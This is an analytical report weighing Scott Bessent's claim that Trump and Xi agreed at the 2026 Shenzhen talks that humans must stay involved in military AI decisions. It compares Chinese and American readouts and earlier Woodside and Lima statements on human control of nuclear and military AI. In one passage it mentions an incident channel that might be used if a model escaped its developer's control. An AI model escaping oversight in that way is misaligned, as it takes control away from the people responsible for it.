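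Inspectors could learn more from the code and from records of past attacks. The Senate committee's draft would require American systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which would help American investigators after a mistake. But the Pentagon would be very unlikely to give those records to Chinese officers, who could use them to work out how to fool the system, and China would have the same reason to withhold its own.

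In a war, each side might get some clues about whether the other was keeping the promise. Most of today's drones depend on a radio link to their operator, and jamming the link makes them crash or drift off course. If a swarm kept finding new targets despite jamming, its opponents could reasonably conclude that no human was approving the attacks, but by then the promise would already have failed.

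The usual reply is that a political commitment can be useful even if nobody can verify it, because officials can build on it when they write doctrine or prepare the next round of talks. The history of Directive 3000.09 offers some support. A former official from the Pentagon office that rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that many people there believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, although it never did. The loosely worded policy had apparently made officials more cautious than the text required, without any foreign inspectors.

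Horowitz also sees value in stating the principle. He told NOTUS in June, five months before the Shenzhen talks, that Congress could make a difference by passing a law to "enshrine" the central role of humans in decisions about force. Such a law would bind the Pentagon, which a remark between presidents does not. For the understanding to have a similar effect, somebody would have to write it down. The Pentagon could do so during its yearly review of the directive, and American and Chinese negotiators could start with something smaller, such as agreeing on whether a person who only watches is "involved".

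The reply is weaker where the two countries treat a vague promise differently. If American officers read it cautiously, as they once read their own directive, while Chinese officers read it through the definitions in the 2022 paper, the United States would accept limits that China did not. The reverse could also happen, and neither side could tell which had happened. Each side would therefore have a reason to choose the loosest of the several readings that Bessent's wording allows.

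## What Trump and the two governments put on record after the talks

A written text could show which of these readings Xi had accepted, if he accepted any. Trump talked about limits on AI with China on the day of the Shenzhen talks and the day after, and China published its account of the meeting within hours. Trump's reported words and the Chinese account are compatible with Bessent's claim, but neither confirms the military part.

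### "Minimum guardrails" and "joint guardrails"

American presidents usually take questions from reporters on foreign trips. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*, reports that Trump did not formally do so in China at the end of this trip. Reporters therefore had no press conference in Shenzhen where they could ask him about military AI while Chinese officials were nearby to dispute his answers.

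According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi had talked about SI and "agreed that we both have a strong interest". He said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and added that "we didn't get into the definition."

These quotations from BigGo Finance, a financial news site, may not be Trump's exact words. The article converts every dollar figure into yen, so it is probably a translation from Japanese, and his words may have gone from English into Japanese and back. The site also uses the word "agree" loosely. It reports that the two leaders agreed to maintain the tariff truce that expires in January, but AsiaOne's Reuters story, published two days later, described the truce's future as a matter for the Miami summit.

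Subject to that caution, Trump used "agreed" in the quoted remarks about the "strong interest", and said "we think" guardrails would be good to have. BigGo Finance reported an agreement to establish the guardrails, which is a stronger claim than Trump's.

Trump's remark "We didn't get into the definition" could mean two things, and BigGo Finance gives both. According to the body of its article, Trump and Xi did not define "minimum"; according to the summary at the top, they did not define superintelligence. If Trump meant the guardrails, the remark is awkward for Bessent, because a rule that no major military operation may start without a human is already a fairly definite guardrail. Trump could have given it as an example, but he didn't in the sentences BigGo Finance quoted. If he meant only the technology, the remark doesn't conflict with Bessent's account, though it would still mean that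 the two presidents had agreed to restrain something without agreeing on what it was.

Trump held his press conference at the White House the next day. In its live coverage, CBS News headed this part "Trump says he and Xi agreed to 'joint guardrails' on AI". The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quoted a full sentence in Russian translation in *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), in which Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that they *would develop* joint guardrails. RIA's word for guardrails literally means "limiters", and its editors explained in brackets that he meant safety rules for AI.

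Trump used the future tense, which the CBS heading drops. Agreeing to develop guardrails leaves open what they will be, whereas Bessent described a principle that the two presidents had already settled. Both accounts could be true if the human role in military decisions was the first guardrail and the rest were to follow, but Trump's sentence doesn't suggest that any had been finished.

None of the RIA sentence, the CBS heading or the NBC remarks as given by BigGo Finance mentions weapons or human involvement. But these are short extracts, and the press conference was long. Trump also talked there about Iran, Ukraine, Mexico, Canada, the midterm elections and a tax on American companies that build data centres overseas. He may have said something about military AI that neither RIA nor CBS reported.

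Trump also had little reason to expect a question about Bessent's claim. CBS posted its item on the AI remark at about 12:42 p.m., and copies of Reuters' story on Bessent went online over about the next 15 minutes. Most of the reporters in the room probably hadn't seen the claim yet, so Trump's remark neither confirmed nor corrected Bessent's account.

In American discussions of AI, "guardrails" can mean almost any limit, from a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a bomb to a law on testing new models. When Bessent complained that Chinese models lacked guardrails, he meant safeguards in commercial software that stop criminals and hostile governments from misusing it. "Joint guardrails" could easily mean that both countries will insist on such safeguards, which would not affect who orders a missile strike.

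On the day of the talks, Trump also spoke against regulating the technology. BigGo Finance quotes him as opposing "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

This is a small problem for Bessent's account. Trump was objecting to rules for the companies that build AI, whereas a rule for the armed forces is an order from the president to people who already work for him. The Pentagon also says it already keeps a human in the loop for critical decisions. Trump could accept the understanding without giving up his opposition to regulation.

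Trump isn't an ideal witness on the details of his own meetings. According to CBS, he told the press conference that he hadn't known his session with Xi and Putin was the first of its kind until reporters said so: "I never knew that. You reported it." If he left out a point about military AI, he may not have thought it worth mentioning, whereas Bessent had spent months working on AI with the Chinese.

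### Other witnesses

In Reuters' story, Bessent is the only official who vouches for the understanding. The most useful American witness would be another participant, and Rubio is the obvious candidate. He was at the Shenzhen talks, his department would normally negotiate a text of this kind, and Ordoñez's article shows him listening in the White House briefing room as Trump spoke.

A Chinese comment would be even more useful, but Reuters' story includes none. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, covered Trump's press conference for Global Times on 21 November, a day after Bessent's interview. They opened with his praise for Shenzhen, which he called "immaculate", and with Chinese observers who hoped his friendly tone would help relations. They also report that he had closely examined the city's roads and steel guardrails.

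Chinese state media were therefore willing to repeat what American leaders said after the trip when it reflected well on China. An American official's statement that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans in charge of weapons would also reflect well on China and would have suited the same article. Global Times led with the roads, but that is only weak evidence, since newspapers choose their openings for many reasons.

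A reporter can ask at one of the Chinese foreign ministry's regular press briefings whether Bessent's description is right. Chinese spokespeople often answer such questions by referring back to the published readout, which would neither confirm nor deny his claim. A plain yes would nearly settle whether Xi accepted the principle. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen still found that neither side had explained how the principle would work, so any comment a Chinese official had made by then apparently hadn't clarified much.

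### The Chinese readout

China's account of the Shenzhen talks is the most important document for testing Bessent's claim, because Xi's own government chose the wording. Xinhua published it in English on the evening of 19 November. The sentence on AI comes late, after trade, drugs, migration and online fraud, and just before Taiwan. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

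The sentence is about AI in general, so it applies as much to a program that runs a power grid as to one that picks targets. The complete English text never mentions weapons, armed forces or military decisions. The sentence is also a proposal by Xi, who said what China and the United States *should* do. Xinhua did not report that Trump accepted it.

Elsewhere in the text, Xinhua reported that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for what China calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The word "agreed" appears nowhere else in the readout. Chinese officials write these summaries carefully, so they evidently chose where to use it. Xi also urged both countries to carry out "the consensus reached by the two heads of state", without listing what the consensus included. That phrase is vague enough that it could cover the understanding Bessent described, or almost anything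 else.

Xinhua issued more than one English version. A longer one, on the website of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, includes more of what Trump said. In it he calls for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The article keeps each president's own term for the technology, AI for Xi and super intelligence for Trump. It adds nothing about military use.

The versions also translate Xi's sentence differently. He warns of AI's "safety risks" on the government's website and of its "security risks" on People's Daily's. Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security, so two translators probably just made different choices, and "security" need not be a hint at military matters.

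An English summary can also leave things out. The shorter version omits Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence, which he presumably made. Officials in Beijing would treat the Chinese text as authoritative, so a mention of the military there would outweigh its absence from the English. But the two English versions of Xi's sentence on AI differ by only one word, so it would be a little surprising if the Chinese sentence contained a whole extra idea.

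The Chinese military's English-language site, China Military, also carried the Xinhua report. It added nothing on military AI, although a new principle for the armed forces would be of most interest there. But Chinese outlets usually reprint Xinhua's reports on Xi word for word, as this site did, so its editors may not have felt free to add anything.

The omission counts against Bessent's account more than the omission of a random topic would. Xi has been publicly arguing for human control of AI, so an agreement from Trump to apply it to the American military would have been a success for him, and Chinese officials like to publish such successes. They included Trump's statement that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", which is useful to China and which an American summary might well have left out. If Trump had clearly accepted a limit on his own forces' use of AI, they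 would have had good reason to include that too.

A published sentence would have bound China's forces too, and Chinese generals may not have wanted one before somebody had worked out what it covered. Xi's general statement places no limits on them. China is willing to publish some agreements with Trump on AI, as the AI incident channel shows, but that channel is a telephone line and doesn't restrict weapons.

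Xi's phrase "under human control" suggests a stronger requirement than Bessent's "involved". But by the loose standard of China's 2022 working paper, Xi's sentence would permit much that Bessent's ban on autonomy in major actions would forbid.

### American and joint documents

The White House published a fact sheet on the whole four-day visit to the Philippines and China, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), at 10:39 a.m. Washington time on 20 November, more than a day after the Shenzhen talks. If the White House regarded the understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, as Bessent did, this is where its staff would have listed it.

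Reuters' story on Bessent appeared about two hours later and did not cite the fact sheet. A reporter who had found the same point in an official document would probably have mentioned it to strengthen the story. The omission is weak evidence that the fact sheet has no such line, because reporters in a hurry often write up only the interview. Until somebody quotes the line or shows that it isn't there, the fact sheet can't be counted for or against Bessent's account.

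Even a clear statement there would show only that Bessent was speaking for the administration. After the mismatch over the name "super intelligence", it would be unwise to rely on the White House's account of what Xi accepted.

The White House also put out a release on Trump's interview with Fox News from Shenzhen, the White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026). The title sounds promising, but the timing is wrong. The release dates the interview to the previous night, 18 November, and an evening broadcast in the United States goes out in the morning in Shenzhen. Trump had probably not sat down with Xi yet. He could have said what he hoped to agree on, but hardly what the two had agreed. (The clip of Bessent that the White House's Rapid Response 47 account posted isn't a separate record either, since it only repeats what he told CNBC.)

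The summit also produced agreements between Trump, Xi and Putin on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News. Trump told reporters that the three had discussed the "responsibility" of being the largest nuclear powers, according to CBS News. A sentence about human control would fit most naturally in a passage on nuclear risks, because Xi had agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

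Such a sentence would only partly support Bessent's account. It would show that Trump was willing to repeat the nuclear principle and that Putin had joined it. But a rule on nuclear launches is much narrower than one on "any military decisions", and Bessent named only Trump and Xi.

The APEC leaders adopted their own text, the Shenzhen Outlook, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). It is unlikely to contain a promise about weapons, because all 21 APEC members, including Taiwan and Hong Kong, have to consent to its texts. A sentence in it on trustworthy or human-centred AI would be compatible with almost any position on drones.

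The table lists these documents and whether each one mentions a human role in military decisions. A document marked "Not established" may still mention one.

| Document | Who chose the wording | AI or nuclear content | Human role in military decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout on the Chinese government and military sites (Xinhua) | China | Xi wants AI always under human control | Absent from the complete English text |
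| Longer readout on People's Daily's site (Xinhua) | China | The same, plus Trump on cooperation in super intelligence | Absent from the complete English text |
| Fact sheet of 20 November (the White House) | United States | Not established | Not established |
| Release on the Fox News interview (the White House) | United States | Super intelligence, in the title | Not established, and the interview probably came before the talks |
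| Results of the three-way meeting (Scripps News) | United States, China and Russia | Nuclear risks | Not established |
| Shenzhen Outlook (China Briefing) | The 21 APEC economies | Not established | Not established |

Neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report on Bessent mentions a joint statement by Trump and Xi, which would be stronger evidence than any row in this table. The only agreement in the readout is to draw up a plan, which would be an odd thing to highlight if the two presidents had also approved a text on military AI.

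### Why the Chinese account leaves the point out

Suppose that Bessent was honestly reporting something he had heard, or heard about. Why would it be missing from the Chinese account?

Trump and Xi may have made only a brief oral agreement. They had a lot to cover in an hour, and interpretation took up part of it. One of them could have said that a machine should never start a war, and the other could have agreed, all in under a minute. Trump's remarks to NBC are consistent with this, because he described a shared interest but gave no definitions. The Chinese readout is consistent too, since the official writing it could reasonably have thought that Xi's sentence on human control already covered the exchange. But this explanation is hard to test, because a polite conversation with no agreement would have left almost the same public record.

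Bessent may also have been summarising Xi's general line and adding the military part himself. The wording offers some support for this, since Xi wants AI to remain "always" under human control and Bessent said that humans should "always" be involved. Xi had urged the same thing at the White House two months before Shenzhen, as the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) shows, while Trump resisted curbs. Bessent had been dealing with China on AI throughout that period, so he had probably come across the phrase many times. If he heard Xi repeat it and saw Trump nod, he could easily have concluded that the two men had agreed.

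But Bessent, unlike Xi, limited the ban on autonomy to "major" military actions and talked about the launch of operations. People who paraphrase a general statement usually make it vaguer, and "major" is the kind of qualification somebody adds to exempt missile defences. These details are some evidence that the talks touched on military use specifically. He might instead have picked up the qualification in Washington, where Pentagon officials already spoke of "critical operational decisions".

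A text still under negotiation would also explain the silence, and it would be the best news for anyone who wants a real rule. In RIA Novosti's report, Trump used the future tense about developing the guardrails with Xi, which suggests they were unfinished. The action plan also points to continuing negotiations. Bessent's odd phrase "when it says that both sides agree" is weaker evidence, but it would make sense if he had seen a draft. However, Bessent spoke of the principle as agreed, and officials usually avoid announcing a result on television while they are still negotiating it. Trump's remark about definitions also counts against this explanation, because a draft would have needed some.

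One government may have wanted the point left out of the published accounts. It was probably not the American one, because Bessent volunteered the claim on CNBC and a White House account shared the clip. If it was China, its officials would have been annoyed when he announced it the next day, and an irritated denial or a pointed "please refer to the readout" would be evidence for this explanation. China's motive would presumably be military, since it has openly published its general position on autonomous weapons. No public remark or document directly supports this explanation, and it requires more assumptions than the others.

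Another possibility is that Bessent mixed up the two meetings. Trump met Xi alone and then met Xi and Putin together on the same day, and the second conversation was about nuclear arms. If the three presidents repeated that humans must decide on nuclear use, Bessent could have recounted this as a broader promise between Trump and Xi. Checking this would require the text on nuclear risks.

The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions combines the first two. On this account, Xi repeated his position on human control, someone applied it to the military, nobody objected, and Bessent made it sound firmer on television. The next simplest explanation is that there was a draft text. These judgements rest on a thin record, and one sentence from a Chinese spokesperson could overturn them.

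### The action plan and the Miami summit

Officials have two obvious chances to put the point in writing. One is the action plan that Trump and Xi agreed to map out. A passage on military AI would fit the "strategic stability" in its title, which in arms control usually means that neither nuclear power has a reason to strike first. A system that could start an attack by itself would threaten that stability.

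Xi uses the phrase much more broadly, though. In the Xinhua readout, it covers the whole relationship, and the specific subjects mentioned near it are trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. A plan that broad could easily include a line on military AI, or leave it out without drawing attention. Xinhua gave no date for the plan and did not say who would write it.

The other chance is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where the unfinished tariff talks will also take up the two presidents' time. Farm exports and tariffs are likely to come first because they have deadlines and lobbyists pressing for action, and nothing happens on 10 January if the two governments still haven't defined "major military action".

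Still, the talks in Miami could be informative without producing a treaty, since a sentence on military AI is easy to add to a readout. If China's readout reports an agreement on military use, that will be evidence of Xi's consent. If only the White House reports one, the evidence for his consent will be hardly better than it was after the CNBC interview. If neither government mentions military use, it will look less likely that a draft is under negotiation and more likely that there was only a passing exchange in Shenzhen.

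## What Washington and Beijing had said earlier about human control of AI

By the time Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, American and Chinese leaders had been discussing AI at their summits for three years. Once, in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This earlier record helps readers judge how much of the understanding Bessent described was new, and Lima shows what the two governments publish when their presidents have clearly agreed on something.

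### The pledge that did not come in 2023

Joe Biden met Xi on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco, during that year's APEC summit. On the Saturday before, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang. Citing two unnamed sources, the article reported that the two presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

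Specialists were sceptical that the two countries would accept a binding limit. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), neither had shown any sign of accepting one, and US law arguably prevents a president from committing to one without Congress. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI.

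After meeting Xi in 2023, Biden announced that experts from the two countries would meet to discuss AI's risks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, about government talks on the risks of advanced systems, and nothing on autonomous weapons or nuclear command. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) also announced the talks. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the agreement to hold them a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

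People who seemed to know about US–China talks had told reporters once before that a deal on AI and drones was coming, and it didn't come. Those unnamed sources were predicting a pledge that either president could still have backed out of, while Bessent gave his name and described a meeting that had already happened. But "agreed" may have been too strong a word in 2026, just as "ban" probably always was for whatever the officials were discussing in 2023.

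Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that human control of nuclear weapons was "the lowest-hanging fruit". He said even "the craziest dictator" could probably accept it, whereas conventional weapons were "a little murkier". Few governments would want a computer to start a nuclear war by itself, but a drone that can find its own targets is useful in a conventional war.

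The United States, Britain and France had promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. American officials included that promise in the first version of their Political Declaration on responsible military AI, in February 2023, but later removed it to avoid putting off other countries. By November, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not. Tong Zhao, a scholar at Carnegie, said that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged.

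### Lima, November 2024

Half of the newspaper's prediction came true a year later, at least as a principle, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, again during an APEC summit. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he adds that the two countries had never made this statement before and that it "will be reflected in the readout".

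Three documents record what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said about AI when they met in Lima in 2024. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and, from its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

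| Subject | White House readout | First Chinese readout | Later Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate internationally, promote "AI for good for all" | Cooperate internationally and promote "AI for good for all", with nothing on risks or safety | All four points |
| Nuclear weapons | The two leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | The two presidents "stressed" the same need | The two presidents "affirmed" it |
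| Other military AI | The two leaders "stressed" the need to weigh the risks and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | The two presidents "stressed" the need to weigh the risks and take a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

The English wording of the nuclear line is the same in all three, apart from the verb. Two officials summarising a conversation separately would be very unlikely to both choose the phrase "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American and Chinese officials almost certainly agreed on the wording beforehand, which would also explain how Sullivan knew it would be in the readout.

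In every version of the nuclear line, both presidents are the grammatical subject. Where they disagreed, each government wrote its own account. On Taiwan, only the Chinese readout has Biden saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", and only the American one has him calling for an end to "destabilizing" Chinese military activity around the island. Xinhua's sentence on AI from Shenzhen, in which Xi alone speaks, is much more like these Taiwan passages than the nuclear line.

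The last row of the table is the most useful for judging Bessent's claim. The first Chinese readout, which the ministry's site dates to 8:28 a.m. on 17 November, does not mention military AI apart from nuclear weapons. Anyone comparing the two governments' accounts then could reasonably have concluded that China had not accepted the American sentence. The spokesperson's overview followed at 12:04 p.m. and included the sentence among the "common understandings achieved at the Lima meeting".

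A Chinese readout can therefore omit a point on military AI that Xi did accept. The 2024 omission was probably for brevity, because the first readout also left out the words about AI risks and safety, which China had no obvious reason to hide. This makes the omission in the Shenzhen readout weaker evidence against Bessent's account than it first appears. But in 2024 China added the missing point within four hours.

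The first Chinese readout of the Lima meeting names only Cai Qi and Wang Yi as attending with Xi, and both were also at the table in Shenzhen. Neither is a defence official, yet the Lima meeting still produced the statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The apparent absence of generals in Shenzhen is therefore no reason to think that the two presidents couldn't have agreed on a military principle there.

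The word "maintain" in the Lima statement implies that humans were already in control, so neither country had to change anything. The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI and is connected to it only by appearing in the paragraph on AI. It is also narrower than the earlier promise by the United States, Britain and France, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. The commitment would be met even if a president had ten minutes to respond to an AI's false report of incoming missiles, because a human would still be making the decision.

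The sentence on other military AI is much broader, but it does not mention human control. After considering the risks carefully, a general could still deploy drones that choose their own targets and claim to have acted prudently.

Even so, according to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the sentence on nuclear weapons was the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the one from Woodside. The two governments had taken a year, with talks on AI in between, to produce that one sentence on the easiest case. Biden had only two months left in office, so he could do little to build on it.

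### February and May 2026

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The United States and China both declined to endorse it.

The refusals don't show that either country opposed human control, since a government can accept a principle but dislike the document or the other countries backing it. China had often avoided such efforts. According to Breaking Defense, it abstained in 2023 when the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 to collect countries' views on autonomous weapons, and preferred the talks in Geneva, where every state has a veto. The American refusal is more surprising, since Washington had spent 2023 recruiting other countries for its own declaration.

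If both governments prefer to avoid multilateral texts, a private understanding between the two presidents might suit them better, because neither would have to accept anyone else's definitions. But nine months before Shenzhen, neither would sign a mild statement on the same subject, which makes them less likely to accept a strict one quickly.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May adds little. The Straits Times reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia was there, so AI was in the background at least as a business matter. The summit produced two new institutions, the Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which deals with matters such as American companies' access to the Chinese market. Neither deals with weapons. Trump and Xi may have talked about military AI in private, but if they had settled the principle in May, Bessent would have had little reason to count it as an achievement of the November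 trip.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first firm results on AI of Trump's second term. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l waterways* (2026), a story by the South Korean news agency Yonhap in The Korea Times, reports that, according to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a channel for "SI incidents".

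None of those lines mentions military use. The word "next" suggests that the White House counted an earlier exchange as the first, most likely Bessent's talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

China did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). It did so the following day. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry published a one-page readout with the incident channel and the AI dialogue in it. As in Lima, a Chinese text confirmed an American claim about AI within about a day. Bessent's claim had no such quick confirmation, and the Chinese silence becomes a little more awkward for him when set beside these two cases. (It isn't a perfect comparison, because both earlier confirmations came in documents that China would have published after the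 summit anyway, whereas Bessent spoke when its readout was already out.)

In September, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, separate from the AI channel, Fortune reports. If an autonomous Chinese drone rammed an American ship, officers could plausibly use either the military line or the AI channel. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent later described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's AI models. His description seems to fit a warning that a model has escaped its developer's control better than a call about a weapon, though it could cover both.

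Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*. The Straits Times reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Eight weeks later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would develop guardrails together. His language, at least, had changed. A rule for the armed forces would have been an easy first concession because it would not restrict AI companies, which makes Bessent's account more plausible. But the guardrails Trump had in mind may not have involved weapons.

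### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, at its 60th-anniversary dinner in New York, Bessent said that at Shenzhen he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Treasury released the text that evening, and Newsroom America summarised it. A report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, carried by The Express Tribune, quotes the same words.

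This speech is a better source for Bessent's views than the CNBC interview. Several officials usually review such a speech before a minister delivers it, so the wording was probably deliberate. The Treasury also published the speech, so readers don't have to rely on a reporter's notes.

Bessent's CNBC account differs from his New York speech in almost every important respect. In the speech, which was about AI in general, he expected an exchange of best practices, which each side could copy or ignore. On CNBC, he reported an agreement on a rule for military decisions, that "humans should always be involved". Only the human role got weaker, since being "firmly in command", as the speech put it, gives a person more authority than being "involved".

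One explanation is that he got more in Shenzhen than he had expected. The change of subject supports this. If he had been repeating his prepared lines, he would probably have mentioned the testing of models again, but he didn't in the sentences Reuters quoted on military AI. Nothing in the reported parts of the speech would have led him to bring up weapons ten days later, so something in between probably did.

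Xi may not have prompted Bessent's remark. The CNBC host may have asked Bessent about weapons first, and he may have answered with a phrase about human judgment that he already knew. By then he also needed results to show from the trip.

Before Bessent went to Shenzhen, he argued in New York that the two countries could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", as The Straits Times quotes him. He also warned the audience there that the two countries' approaches would not always converge. On CNBC, his answer about the AI race made much the same point about competition and leadership.

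Xinhua's report on the dinner, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the AI dialogue and its aim of preventing misunderstandings. It omitted the phrase about human judgment, even though that was the part of the American cabinet member's speech closest to what Xi had been saying for months.

Chinese state media reported no American concession on human control after Shenzhen, which suggests that Trump made none. But Shi and Liu had the chance to report such a concession nine days earlier and did not. Their omission weakens the inference only a little, because they were writing a short news story about a dinner, which needs much less care than an official account of a summit.

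### A continuation or a new step?

The 2024 Lima statement on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments recorded it in nearly the same words. Bessent's version covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, but it rests on his account alone. The Lima statement is therefore still the best evidence of what China has accepted.

There is a good case that the understanding merely continued earlier positions, which would make Bessent's claim quite believable but not very important. Every part of it already existed by November 2026. Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear use and had called for prudence with other military AI. Xi was asking for human control of AI in general, and Bessent wanted human judgment in command. Somebody only had to combine these in one sentence. Xi would have had little reason to object, and Trump could have agreed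 without thinking of it as a new commitment.

The wording from Lima is the best argument on the other side. In the American readout, the negotiators called for human control in the sentence on nuclear weapons but only for prudence in the adjacent sentence on other military AI. They could easily have called for human control in both, and the difference was almost certainly deliberate, since it matches what Wang had said a year earlier about the two kinds of weapons. To extend human involvement to all military decisions, Trump and Xi would have had to go beyond a limit their countries' negotiators had set two years before, which neither country had shown any wish to do in A Coruña.

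That would be a real change in policy, and a reader should want more than a television interview before believing in it.

The claim's plausibility therefore depends on which of his three versions Bessent meant. The launch rule, under which nobody may start a major operation without a human, is close to what the two governments affirmed in Lima, because starting a war is a rare and grave decision, much like using nuclear weapons. The involvement rule goes further on paper, but it is loose enough that both could probably accept it. The autonomy rule is the hardest to reconcile with their earlier positions, because it would limit how the two armies fight once a war has begun. Neither government had accepted a limit of that kind from the other in 2023, in 2024 or at the Washington summit in September.
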